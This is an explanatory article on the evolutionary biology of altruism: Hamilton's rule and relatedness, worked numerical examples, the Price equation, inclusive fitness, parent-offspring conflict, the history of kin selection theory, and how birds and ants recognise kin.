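# The evolutionary origins of altruism: how selection on genes produces cooperative individuals

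## What biologists mean by altruism, and why it is a puzzle

In evolutionary biology, altruism is behaviour that reduces the number of offspring an organism leaves and increases the number that another organism leaves. It is common among animals that live in groups and is extreme in the social insects, most of which never breed. Natural selection favours whatever makes an organism leave more offspring, so it ought to remove such behaviour. Biologists have tried to explain why it persists since Charles Darwin raised the problem in 1859. Some of their explanations rely on help among relatives, others on competition between groups or on help that is later returned, and biologists still disagree about how these fit together.

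Ant workers are the most extreme example. They build and guard the nest, find food and tend the larvae, while the queen lays the eggs. In many species the workers are sterile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes such workers as maximally altruistic, since they leave no offspring while their labour greatly increases the number the queen leaves. In a milder example, grown birds of many species spend the breeding season at another pair's nest, feeding the young and keeping predators away, when they might have tried to raise a brood of their own. Vervet monkeys call out when they see a predator, which warns the rest of the group but also draws the predator's attention to the caller.

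### Genes, alleles and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that an organism inherits from its parents and affects how its body or behaviour develops. Members of a species may carry different versions of a gene, called alleles. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If 100 out of 1,000 copies are one allele, that allele's frequency is 10%.

Fitness is the expected number of offspring an individual leaves. Biologists use the expected number because the actual number depends partly on luck. Lightning may kill a healthy animal before it breeds, however useful its traits. Natural selection favors an allele when the allele alters a trait of its carriers in a way that increases its share of the next generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* explains that this usually happens because the trait gives its bearer more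 offspring, which inherit the allele. Most of the theory of altruism concerns the other ways an allele can spread through its effect on a trait.

When biologists speak of an allele "for" helping, they mean one whose carriers are somewhat more likely to help than carriers of the alternative allele. Learning and circumstance can still have a large effect on what any one animal does.

### Four kinds of social behaviour

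Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime fitness and raises another's. The actor's loss is the cost, *c*, and the recipient's gain is the benefit, *b*, both measured in offspring. The definition does not depend on motive, so an ant can be an altruist without wanting anything. Whether people or other animals ever care about another's welfare for its own sake is a separate question.

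The British biologist William Hamilton, whose 1964 papers founded the modern theory of altruism, classified social behaviours into four types, according to whether the behaviour helps or harms the actor and whether it helps or harms the recipient.

| | Recipient's fitness rises | Recipient's fitness falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor's fitness rises** | Mutual benefit: a bird joins a flock, and every member's risk from predators falls | Selfishness: a young cuckoo throws its host's chicks out of the nest |
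| **Actor's fitness falls** | Altruism: a sterile ant rears the queen's offspring | Spite: a bacterium bursts and releases a toxin that kills its competitors |

Hamilton named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. He left the top left-hand cell unnamed, and biologists have since given it several names. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed "mutual benefit" in *Social semantics* because the two usual names, "cooperation" and "mutualism", already had other uses, though Foster (2008) keeps "mutualism" in *Altruism*. West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. This includes all altruism and some mutual benefit. An elephant that drops dung benefits itself and also feeds dung beetles, but it is not cooperating, because nobody thinks that feeding beetles is part of why elephants produce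 dung.

In this definition, cost and benefit are changes in an individual's own number of offspring, with no comparison to its companions. Suppose an act gives the actor 10 extra offspring and its partner 20. The American biologist David Sloan Wilson calls such an act weakly altruistic because the actor falls behind its partner. Under the definition used here, it is mutual benefit. The actor always leaves 10 more offspring than it otherwise would have, whoever its partner is, so the behaviour can spread among strangers who meet at random and is not a puzzle.

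The word "lifetime" also matters, because a helper at the nest may give up offspring in one season but gain more later. Its help would count as altruism over that season alone, since it raises no young and another pair raises more. But if helpers are more likely than other birds to take over a breeding position in the group later, and the offspring a bird gains this way outnumber those it gave up, its help is mutual benefit. The same is true if extra young make the group larger and a larger group keeps all its members safer, including the helper. Feeding another pair's chick can therefore be either altruism or mutual benefit, and observers can't tell which just by watching the nest.

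To tell whether helping is altruistic, a field biologist would have to follow helpers for the rest of their lives and estimate how many young they would have had without helping. This is very hard, and West and colleagues concede that it is sometimes useful to describe behaviour by its immediate effects because the later ones can't be observed. They still defend the lifetime measure because ordinary selection on individuals can explain a loss that brings the actor a larger gain later, whereas a loss the actor never recovers needs a different kind of explanation. I think this reason is good even where the data are poor. By this measure, favours exchanged between unrelated animals, usually called "reciprocal altruism", are not altruism as long as the actor gains more than it loses.

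A sterile worker ant loses no offspring by making one more foraging trip, which makes the trip slightly harder to classify as altruism. The ant lost its chance to reproduce by developing as a worker rather than through any single act. Foster counts behaviour as altruism when its effect on the actor's reproduction is negative or zero, so the foraging trip qualifies.

### The puzzle in numbers

In a hypothetical large population, every individual would leave 10 offspring if none helped another. One individual in ten carries an allele for helping. Each of these altruists helps one other individual, picked at random, which leaves the altruist with one fewer offspring (*c* = 1) and the recipient with three more (*b* = 3). For simplicity, offspring always carry the same allele as their parent.

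Because the altruists choose at random, everyone has the same chance of receiving help. There is one act of help for every ten individuals, so the average individual gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 offspring from the help of others, whether it carries the allele or not. Only the altruists pay:

- an altruist leaves on average 10 − 1 + 0.3 = 9.3 offspring;
- a non-altruist leaves on average 10 + 0.3 = 10.3.

The population averages (0.1 × 9.3) + (0.9 × 10.3) = 10.2. Altruists produce 0.93 of that 10.2, so the frequency of the allele falls from 10% to about 9.1% in one generation. It falls to 8.3% in the next and to about 1% after 23 generations.

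The allele declines even if the benefit is larger, because the benefit reaches both types equally and altruists still average exactly *c* fewer offspring than the others. If each act gave 30 offspring instead of three, altruists would average 12 and the others 13, and the allele would still decline to 9.3%, a slightly smaller drop than before.

Altruism's benefit to the population does not solve the puzzle. If everybody carried the allele, everybody would leave 10 − 1 + 3 = 12 offspring, compared with 10 in a population without it. But a single non-altruist among them would leave 13. Its descendants would have the same advantage, and their share would grow until the average fell back to 10. This is why the good of the species, once a common explanation among biologists, cannot explain altruism by itself. Similarly, a vervet monkey that keeps quiet hears the others' calls without taking the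 risk of calling.

The puzzle assumes that altruists help recipients at random, which may not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters with a game in which individuals meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 offspring each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish individual gets 20 and the altruist gets none. If altruists make up 10% of the population and pairs form at random, altruists average 1.1 offspring and selfish individuals average 6.5. If individuals always met their own type, the averages would be 11 and 5, so altruists would do better. For altruism to spread, recipients must be more likely than the average individual to carry the altruist's allele. Hamilton's rule gives how much more likely they must be for a given cost and benefit.

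### Darwin's sterile insects

Darwin (1859), in *The Origin of Species*, called sterile insects a "special difficulty" that had at first seemed to him fatal to his whole theory. The sterility of some ants, which is closer to the modern puzzle, troubled him rather little. If it was "profitable to the community" for a number of workers to be born unable to breed, he saw no great obstacle to selection producing them. He worried more about how workers had come to differ so much from their parents, in the shape of the thorax or the loss of wings and eyes, when a sterile animal cannot pass on its traits.

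Darwin's answer was that selection can act on families. A breeder who likes the meat of a slaughtered ox cannot breed from the ox, but he can breed from the cattle that produced it. In the same way, fertile ants whose sterile offspring served the colony well would leave more fertile offspring too, and these would inherit the tendency to produce such workers. In present-day terms, a queen can carry an allele that has its effect only in her workers. Family matters because, as the numbers above show, benefit to the community was not enough to save the allele for helping when the community's members were unrelated. Without a theory of genes, Darwin could not say how closely related the family had to be, and a century passed before Hamilton supplied the calculation. According to *Darwin's ‘one special difficulty’* (Herbers, 2009), biologists were still arguing on Darwin's two-hundredth birthday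 about how much of insect sociality that calculation explains.

### What "selfish gene" means

The British biologist Richard Dawkins called genes selfish in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. He meant that the alleles we find in organisms today are mostly those whose effects, in past environments, caused more copies of them to reach later generations. Readers have often thought he meant that genes are greedy or make their carriers greedy. But genes are molecules and have no desires, and his claim is about which alleles spread, not about how their carriers behave towards one another or what they feel.

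An allele that makes an ant rear the queen's young can be selfish in this sense even though the ant is an altruist, because the copies that multiply can be in bodies other than the ant's own. Altruism by definition does not increase the altruist's own fitness, but the gene's-eye view lets biologists ask a different question that does have answers: how could an act that leaves its performer with fewer offspring still increase the number of copies of the allele that causes it?

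Behaviour can still count as altruistic if it evolved by spreading the genes behind it. Some people deny this because the genes benefited, but the same is true of every inherited trait that natural selection has produced, including thick fur and good eyesight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out that this argument would restrict the word "altruistic" to behaviour that could not evolve by natural selection.

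### Ultimate and proximate explanation

Separating two meanings of "why does it do that?" clears up much of the confusion. An ultimate explanation covers why selection favoured a behaviour, which means how the behaviour helped the alleles behind it spread. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the individual, such as a reflex, a hormone or a desire.

The standard illustration is the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, which carry broken eggshells out of their nests after the chicks hatch. West and colleagues describe his two explanations. The proximate one is that a gull tends to remove an object from its nest if the object is white or egg-coloured, has a frilly edge and is about as light as a feather. The ultimate one is that removing the shells makes herring gulls and other predators less likely to find the brood. Both explanations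 can be true, and a gull can respond to frilly edges without any notion that a predator might find its chicks.

West and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who punished others for failing to cooperate showed activity in the dorsal striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward. People therefore seem to punish because they find it satisfying. This is a proximate explanation, and it does not explain why people evolved to find punishment satisfying. West and colleagues argue that punishing must have increased fitness, either directly or through relatives. That may be too strong, since a taste for punishing could also be a side effect of another trait that selection favoured. But they are right that brain scans cannot show why the taste evolved, and we could not infer what punishers felt from even a complete account of the fitness benefits.

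## Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

In the earlier example, the allele for helping declined because altruists picked their recipients at random. Under Hamilton's rule, the allele spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost as before and *r* is relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the altruist's allele. It is 1 for a clone and 0 for an individual no more likely than average to carry the allele.

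### Deriving the rule

Suppose individuals meet in pairs and each altruist helps its partner. The helping allele has frequency *p*. With probability *r*, the two partners are of the same type because they inherited the same allele from a recent ancestor. With probability 1 − *r*, they have no such link, and an individual's partner is an altruist with probability *p*, whatever the individual's own type.

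An altruist's partner is therefore an altruist with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. A non-altruist's partner can be an altruist only when the link is absent, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*. If everyone would leave *w*₀ offspring without any helping, then on average:

- an altruist leaves *w*₀ − *c* + *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] offspring;
- a non-altruist leaves *w*₀ + *b*(1 − *r*)*p*.

Altruists leave on average *rb* − *c* more offspring than non-altruists, so the allele for altruism spreads when this difference is positive. The difference does not depend on the allele's frequency *p*, so in this simple model the allele either rises from rarity until everyone carries it or declines until it is gone.

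The earlier example had a baseline of 10 offspring, an allele frequency of 10%, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. The table compares random partners with partners related by 0.5, the value for full siblings. In a species with two parents, an individual passes any particular copy of a gene to only half of its offspring, but this is equally true of altruists and non-altruists, so it does not change the comparison.

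| | Random partners (*r* = 0) | Full siblings (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist | 10% | 55% |
| Chance that a non-altruist's partner is an altruist | 10% | 5% |
| Average offspring of an altruist | 9.3 | 10.65 |
| Average offspring of a non-altruist | 10.3 | 10.15 |
| Average offspring in the population | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Allele's frequency in the next generation | 9.1% | 10.4% |

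Help adds an average of 0.3 offspring per individual in both columns. Among siblings, however, altruists gain an average of 1.65 offspring from help and non-altruists 0.15, and the allele's frequency passes 50% after about 47 generations. The allele would not spread among half-siblings, whose relatedness is 0.25, because altruists would average 9.975 offspring and non-altruists 10.225.

Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, reached the condition by considering the gene pool, meaning all the copies of a gene in the population. An allele for altruism spreads if the behaviour has the net effect of adding genes among which the allele is more common than it is in the pool. In the sibling example, each act costs one offspring that would have carried the allele and adds three that each carry it with probability 0.55. The net gain is two offspring and, on average, 0.65 copies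 of the allele, a concentration of 32.5% compared with 10% in the pool.

Concentration matters because an allele can gain copies while its share of the pool falls. If the benefit were 1.9 instead of 3, each act would add 1.045 copies and remove one. The net gain of 0.045 copies would come with 0.9 extra offspring, a concentration of only 5%, and the allele's share would fall. This agrees with Hamilton's rule, since 0.5 × 1.9 is less than 1.

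### Relatedness from a family tree

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one of them, picked at random, to each offspring. Each link between a parent and an offspring therefore halves the chance that a particular copy is passed on. Biologists calculate the relatedness of two animals by tracing each path that joins them through a common ancestor, multiplying one half by itself once for every link in the path, and adding the results for all the paths.

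For two first cousins, one path runs from one cousin up to her mother, up again to the grandmother, down to the aunt and down to the other cousin. It has four links, so it contributes ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16. The path through the grandfather contributes another 1/16, so the cousins' relatedness is 1/8.

| Relative | Paths | *r* | Benefit needed for a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | same genes throughout | 1 | more than 1 |
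| Full sibling | two, of two links each | 1/2 | more than 2 |
| Half-sibling | one, of two links | 1/4 | more than 4 |
| Niece or nephew | two, of three links each | 1/4 | more than 4 |
| First cousin | two, of four links each | 1/8 | more than 8 |

The benefit in Hamilton's rule is an act's effect on the recipients' fitness, which can be small even when the act reaches many animals. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, gave the example of an alarm call that warns hundreds of birds in a flock. Without the call, the predator would hardly have surprised more than one of them, so the number of birds warned makes little difference to the benefit.

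A parent and its offspring also have a relatedness of 1/2. Hamilton concluded that this relationship is special only in being close and running one way, from parent to offspring. A mother who feeds her young and an animal that feeds its sister are both helping a relative that has an even chance of carrying a copy of any given allele in the helper. Only feeding the sister can be altruism in the biological sense, because a mother's surviving young count towards her own fitness.

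The figure of 1/2 is an average for full siblings. At any one gene, they have a one-in-four chance of having inherited the same two copies from their parents, a one-in-two chance of sharing one copy, and a one-in-four chance of sharing none, whereas a parent and child always share exactly one.

A sibling has inherited the altruist's allele from the same parent with probability 1/2. Otherwise, its copy is in effect a random draw from the population. If the allele's frequency is 10%, the probability that the sibling carries it is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55, the figure in the first table.

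Family trees give only an approximate measure of relatedness, as Hamilton acknowledged. When selection is strong, a spreading allele will turn up in an animal's descendants more often than repeated halving predicts. The fractions also fail for a new mutation, because the chance that an animal's siblings carry it depends on when it arose among the cells that produce the parent's eggs or sperm. The fractions become roughly right after some generations.

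### Measuring against the population average

The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected in 1978 that the relatedness fractions were misleading. Members of a species have the same version of almost all their genes, so a child shares far more than half its genes with its mother. The figure of one half applies only to genes in which its parents differ. Washburn argued that if sharing genes were a reason to help, people should help strangers almost as readily as siblings, and should help chimpanzees too. In *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, Dawkins (1979) listed the idea that selection should favour universal altruism among the common errors about Hamilton's theory.

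Selection acts on differences between alleles, so where everyone has the same version of a gene, there is no alternative for it to replace. This is a better reply than saying that only copies inherited from a recent ancestor count. An allele has the same effect however an animal inherited it, and, as Dawkins pointed out, selection does not distinguish between copies by how they were inherited.

Suppose the helping allele has reached 99% and altruists help strangers at random. An altruist's help reaches another carrier 99 times in 100, so this case is about as favorable to Washburn's argument as possible. With the same costs and benefits as before, altruists average 10 − 1 + (0.99 × 3) = 11.97 offspring. The few non-altruists receive just as much help but give none, so they average 12.97. The allele declines even though nearly all the help goes to its carriers.

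Helping siblings would change this. An altruist's sibling would carry the allele with probability 0.995 and a non-altruist's with probability 0.495. The difference is 0.5, the same as when the allele's frequency was 10%, while the difference for strangers is zero at both frequencies. Dawkins made the point by comparing altruists that help everybody with altruists that help only kin. Universal altruists help both kinds, whereas kin altruists' help goes disproportionately to other kin altruists, so kin altruists replace universal ones.

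Relatedness is therefore a difference between two probabilities: the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a non-altruist's partner is. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives this definition for models with two types of individual and also a statistical one that covers more cases. In the statistical version, *g* stands for the actor's genetic value, here 1 if it carries the allele and 0 if it does not, and *g*′ for the partner's. Then

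*r* = Cov(*g*′, *g*) / Var(*g*).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when partners tend to be above or below the average together and zero when one partner's value gives no information about the other's. The variance, Var, measures how much individuals differ. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts the partner's value from the actor's. In the sibling example, the predicted value is 0.05 for *g* = 0 and 0.55 for *g* = 1, so the slope is 0.5. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.045 and the variance is 0.09.

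A person's relatedness (*r*) to a brother is only one half, yet people share 99% of their genes with chimpanzees, as Gardner notes in *Hamilton's Rule* (2015). Relatedness and the percentage of shared genes are different measures. *The genetical theory of kin selection* (2011) attributes part of the confusion in the field to researchers using raw genetic similarity, or position in a family tree, in place of *r*.

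The regression measures genetic similarity between partners, whatever its cause. Partners may resemble each other more than strangers do because they are kin, or because they carry a gene whose carriers could recognise one another. Relatedness is negative if partners carry the allele less often than average. An allele that makes individuals reduce their own fitness to harm such partners can then spread, which is how Hamilton's rule explains spite.

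### The rule from the Price equation

The derivation with pairs used two types and a fixed probability of a link. A more general derivation uses an equation that the American theorist George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of any inherited quantity changes from one generation to the next:

*w̄*Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *g*) + E(*w*Δ*g*)

- *w* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the population's average.
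- *g* is the individual's genetic value, as above. Its average across the population is the allele's frequency, *p*, and Δ*p* is the change in that frequency over one generation.
- Cov(*w*, *g*) is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive when carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers.
- E(*w*Δ*g*) is the part due to biased inheritance. Δ*g* is the difference between a parent's value and the average value it passes on, and E means the average over all parents. If inheritance is fair, this term is zero.

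The selection term follows from counting offspring. When offspring resemble their parents, the allele's frequency among the offspring is the number born to carriers divided by the total number born, or E(*wg*)/*w̄*. Subtracting the old frequency, *p*, and multiplying by *w̄* gives E(*wg*) − *w̄p*, which is the definition of the covariance between *w* and *g*.

To get Hamilton's rule, write an individual's fitness as a baseline, minus the cost if it is an altruist, plus the benefit if its partner is one:

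*w* = *w*₀ − *cg* + *bg*′

The baseline is the same for everybody and has no covariance with anything. The cost contributes −*c*Var(*g*), because the covariance of *g* with itself is its variance. The benefit contributes *b*Cov(*g*′, *g*), which equals *rb*Var(*g*) by the definition of relatedness. With fair inheritance, then,

*w̄*Δ*p* = Var(*g*)(*rb* − *c*).

Average fitness is positive, and so is the variance as long as both alleles are present, so the allele spreads exactly when *rb* exceeds *c*. The equation also gives how fast it spreads. In the sibling example, the right-hand side is 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045. Dividing by the average fitness of 10.2 gives a rise in allele frequency of 0.0044, from 10% to about 10.4%.

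In this version, *g* could be the number of copies an animal carries, or an inherited tendency that varies by degrees, rather than just 0 or 1. This version also gives the exact measure of relatedness that family trees only approximate. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, recounts that Hamilton had only a rough description of the right measure until 1970, when he used Price's equation to show that it was the regression coefficient. The derivation assumes that costs and benefits add up, and biologists disagree about how useful the rule is when they do not.

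### Inclusive fitness

A queen ant lays the eggs, but many of her offspring survive only because workers feed them. A biologist can credit those offspring to the queen, who produced them, or to the workers, who kept them alive. Both methods predict the same evolutionary change, as long as the biologist doesn't mix them.

In the derivations above, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it has, including those that result from its neighbours' help. Hamilton called this neighbour-modulated fitness. In the sibling example it is 10.65 for an altruist and 10.15 for a non-altruist.

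Inclusive fitness credits offspring to the individual whose behaviour produced them. Hamilton described it as an animal's own reproduction, "stripped" of its neighbours' effects, whether helpful or harmful, and then "augmented" by the animal's effects on its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. In the example, an altruist scores 10 − 1 for its own reproduction and 0.5 × 3 for its effect on its sibling, a total of 10.5. A non-altruist scores 10, so the difference is 0.5 offspring, the same as under the other count.

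A common mistake is to add the weighted effects on relatives without first subtracting the offspring due to help received. An offspring that exists because of a sister's help then counts in full for its parent and again, at half weight, for the sister. This double counting can reverse the prediction. If the benefit were 1.5 instead of 3, *rb* would be 0.75, less than the cost of 1, and the allele should decline. Altruists would leave 9.825 offspring on average, compared with 10.075 for non-altruists. Adding 0.75 to the altruists' average for the help they gave would raise it to 10.575 and lead to the wrong conclusion that altruism was spreading.

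A relative's offspring count towards an individual's inclusive fitness only if the individual's own behaviour added them. A bird with five breeding sisters therefore does not have higher inclusive fitness than an only chick just because it has more nieces and nephews.

Hamilton had a practical reason for preferring the second count. He could calculate the consequences of what an individual gives its relatives from *r* alone, whereas calculating what it receives from them required the allele frequencies and the chances that each relative shares two copies, one copy or none. He then proved that, in his model, the population's average inclusive fitness always rises under selection when individuals only benefit their neighbours. If they can also do harm, selection still pushes towards higher inclusive fitness but may overshoot.

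The result lets biologists reason about social behaviour as if animals were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, proposed that behaviour evolves so that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness. The word "seem" is important because inclusive fitness explains why a behaviour evolved (its ultimate cause), but not the mechanism that produces it in the individual (its proximate cause).

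An animal that has finished breeding has no more offspring to lose, so the cost in Hamilton's rule is zero, and any positive relatedness to its neighbours is enough for selection to favour helping them. Hamilton applied this to a study of moths by the biologist David Blest. A predator that finds a camouflaged moth learns how to spot others, so an old camouflaged moth helps its neighbours by dying soon after it breeds. A moth with warning colours helps by staying alive, since a young predator may learn from it to avoid the pattern. Blest had found that, as expected, camouflaged species died sooner after breeding than species with warning colours. Hamilton thought that selection of this kind would usually be weak.

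In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) separates three ideas that biologists often treat as one. Kin selection is a process in nature, Hamilton's rule is a statement about change in a population, and inclusive fitness is a property of an individual. Inclusive fitness is the most demanding of the three. To credit an ant larva to a particular worker, a biologist must divide the queen's reproduction into parts that each come from one worker's behaviour, which is impossible if the workers together achieve something that none achieves alone. Birch agrees with critics that inclusive fitness depends on the assumption that reproduction can be divided in this way.

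### Conflict between parents and offspring

Hamilton's rule limits selfishness as well as altruism. An animal that takes food from a full sibling gains inclusive fitness if its own benefit is more than half of the sibling's loss. Hamilton calculated that the threshold for a half-sibling is a quarter of the loss, and it is lower still for more distant relatives.

In 1974 the American biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that differences in relatedness put offspring in conflict with their parents. A mother is related by one half to each of her young, but each of them is related by 1 to itself and by one half to a full sibling. Selection therefore favours young that take more than their mother would give.

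Weaning is an example. Suppose successive weeks of milk raise a calf's chance of survival by 40, 25, 16, 8 and 4 percentage points, and each week of feeding lowers a future calf's chance by 12 points. Selection on mothers favours stopping after the third week, because a fourth would lower the future calf's chance by more than it raised the present calf's. Selection on calves gives the future calf's loss only half the weight, or 6 points, so it favours a fourth week. If the next calf will have a different father, the loss counts for only 3 points, and selection on calves favours a fifth week too.

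The same arithmetic applies to how siblings treat one another. A parent gains whenever one of its young helps another at a benefit greater than the cost, but the helper gains only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. For acts in between, such as one with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.5, Trivers expected parents to encourage more generosity than their young would otherwise show. Since the young are smaller and weaker, he expected them to resist by psychological means more than by force, for instance by acting hungrier than they are.

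Parent-offspring conflict theory specifies how far the interests of parent and offspring diverge, but not how a real family will behave. It is consistent with both a tantrum at weaning and a quiet weaning in which the mother gets her way. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had made few testable predictions. He was more hopeful about newer models that predict how the conflict ends.

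### From Fisher to Hamilton

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had part of the idea in 1930, while trying to explain why some caterpillars taste bad. A bird has to bite a caterpillar to learn that it is distasteful, which usually kills the caterpillar. Fisher noticed that many such caterpillars live in groups, probably of siblings, and that the bird then avoids the rest of the group. He wrote that protecting siblings would be half as effective as protecting the individual itself, but that the effect "applies to the whole of a possibly numerous brood". He explained the heroic ideal in warlike societies similarly, by the prestige that a hero's death brought to his kin. Hamilton thought that Fisher had overlooked more distant relatives, who matter less individually but are more numerous.

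J. B. S. Haldane, another British geneticist, came closer in a popular article in 1955. He imagined a rare gene that makes a person jump into a flooded river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. The rescuer's own child or sibling has an even chance of carrying the gene, so rescuing them saves an average of five copies for each one lost. For a nephew or grandchild the ratio is two and a half to one, and for a first cousin the advantage is very slight. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

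Hamilton credited Haldane with essentially the same argument for altruism as his own, though Haldane's version was not fully explicit and seemed to apply only to rare genes. He also remarked that Haldane had not asked whether a gene lost in an adult is worth the same as a gene saved in a child. An adult may have many breeding years ahead or very few, and a child may die before it breeds.

Hamilton worked out the general theory as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, in reaction to the "good of the species" explanations he had encountered as an undergraduate. According to Gardner, he wrote the long mathematical paper first, but a referee asked him to split it in two. While it was held up in review, he sent a short summary to *Nature*, which rejected it at once and suggested a psychology or sociology journal. *The American Naturalist* published the summary in 1963, and the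 long paper followed in two parts in 1964.

In his summary of less than three pages, Hamilton wrote the rule as *k* > 1/*r*, where *k* is the recipient's gain divided by the altruist's loss. He concluded that an animal acting on this principle would give up its life to save more than two brothers, "but not for less". He already described relatedness as a regression, and treated the fractions calculated from family trees as a close estimate of it when selection is slow. His 1964 papers added inclusive fitness and the proofs about it.

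The referee was the British biologist John Maynard Smith, who published his own article on kin selection in 1964. He later credited the basic insight to Haldane several times. Hamilton resented this, and his relations with Maynard Smith never fully recovered. Haldane does deserve credit for the calculation about the river, but neither he nor Fisher gave a condition that covers any relative at any cost and benefit. Frank judges that nobody before Hamilton had stated the underlying principle clearly. The name "Hamilton's rule" dates from a 1977 paper on kin selection by the American ecologist Eric Charnov.

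## How help comes to be directed at carriers of the same gene

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors altruism only if help reaches carriers of the altruist's allele more often than it would by chance. A helper can respond only to what it sees, hears, smells or touches, not to another animal's genome, so some cue or circumstance must be correlated with carrying the allele.

Biologists know of three ways that help comes to be directed at carriers of the same gene. Animals may recognise relatives by cues such as a familiar call. They may stay near their birthplace, so most of their neighbours are relatives. More rarely, a gene may give its carriers both a mark and a tendency to help others with that mark. All three occur even in microbes, according to *Variation at an adhesin locus suggests sociality in natural populations*.

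### Recognising kin by cues

The simplest cue to kinship is place. A bird that feeds whatever it finds in its nest is nearly always feeding its own young, and *Kith or Kin?* (Leedale, Li and Hatchwell, 2020) describes this rule as effective and widespread. Arabian babblers, which raise young in groups, feed all the nestlings in their territory at similar rates, related or not. A male dunnock may share a mate with another male, and he refines the rule slightly by being more likely to feed a female's brood if he mated with her while she was fertile.

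Brood parasites exploit the rule of feeding whatever is in the nest. A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick throws out the hosts' eggs or young, and the warblers feed it until it is several times their size. Raising the cuckoo does not help the warblers pass on their genes, but following the rule still does on average, as long as most nests contain no cuckoo. Some hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. This protects them only if they can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own, and a host that is too strict will sometimes throw out its own egg.

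Every recognition cue involves a trade-off between two errors, because kin vary and some non-kin resemble them. An animal makes an acceptance error when it treats a non-relative as kin, and a rejection error when it treats a relative as non-kin. A stricter standard makes acceptance errors less common but rejection errors more common. Which standard selection favours depends on how often the animal meets kin and non-kin, and on how much each error reduces its inclusive fitness.

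Place is of little use for identifying relatives once the young have left the nest. Birds that help relatives as adults mostly rely on familiarity: they learn early in life to recognise the individuals around them and later favour them. Researchers have separated familiarity from relatedness by cross-fostering, or moving eggs or nestlings to another pair's nest. Seychelles warblers in these experiments grew up to help the birds that had fed them, even when those birds were not their closest relatives. Relying on familiarity can also lead birds to reject relatives, since a full sibling from another year's brood may be a stranger.

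Long-tailed tits, small woodland birds, show how such a cue works. Predators destroy most of their nests, and some of the birds that lose a brood late in the season, mainly males, then help feed another pair's young. Relatives tend to nest near one another, but most neighbours are unrelated, so a helper that chose the nearest nest would often help strangers. *Kin discrimination in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Ross and colleagues, 2001) reports that breeding birds responded differently to recorded calls of kin and non-kin. *Learned kin recognition cues in a social bird* (Sharp and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments showing that nestlings learn these calls from the adults that feed them, so a nestling moved to another nest learns the calls of its foster family.

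In *Helping decisions and kin recognition in long-tailed tits*, Leedale, Lachlan and colleagues (2020) tested whether helpers use calls to choose whom to help. They recorded 1,116 calls from 98 birds near Sheffield and compared each helper's calls with those of the male it helped and of other males nesting within 750 metres. Helpers chose males that sounded more like themselves. Ten of the 19 helpers assisted an apparently unrelated male. These males sounded as much like their helpers as helped relatives did, and more like them than the unrelated males they did not help, as we would expect if helpers sometimes mistake similar-sounding males for kin. But the sample was small, and the link between call similarity and kinship was very weak across the whole population. Helpers also fed broods at a higher rate when they were more closely related to them, but not when the male sounded more like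 them, so they probably use other cues too.

Such mistakes are common. *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird* reports that about 30% of helpers in a larger sample were at unrelated nests. A lenient standard for recognizing kin may still suit this species, because a helper has already lost its own brood and gives up no chance to breed that year.

In phenotype matching, an animal recognises kin it has never met by comparing them with a template learned from its own features or those of relatives it knows. Belding's ground squirrels seem to use both phenotype matching and familiarity. Ants do something similar with scent. *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* describes how a worker compares the waxy hydrocarbons on another ant's body with a template of her colony's scent, and shuns or attacks the ant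 if the two differ too much. The colony's scent changes with conditions, and workers update the template through contact with nestmates.

*Divide and conquer* explains that colony scent keeps relatedness within the colony high by keeping outsiders away. But the scent identifies membership rather than ancestry, so a worker can mistake an unrelated insect that has acquired the colony's odour for kin, or a sister whose odour has changed for an outsider.

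Inherited cues can also lose the variation that makes them useful. If animals help those who share their scent or call, individuals with a common version meet more matching partners and receive more help than individuals with a rare one. The common version spreads until everyone has it, and then it no longer distinguishes kin from strangers. Learned cues and cues with many components are less vulnerable to this. Leedale and colleagues found no convincing case of entirely genetic kin recognition among cooperatively breeding birds.

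### Staying near one's birthplace

Hamilton saw that altruism might not need recognition. If animals settle close to where they were born, their neighbours will tend to be kin, and help given to any neighbour will tend to reach carriers of the same allele. But those neighbours also compete for the same food and breeding places. In 1992 the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that, in the simplest model of such a population, the competition exactly cancels the benefit.

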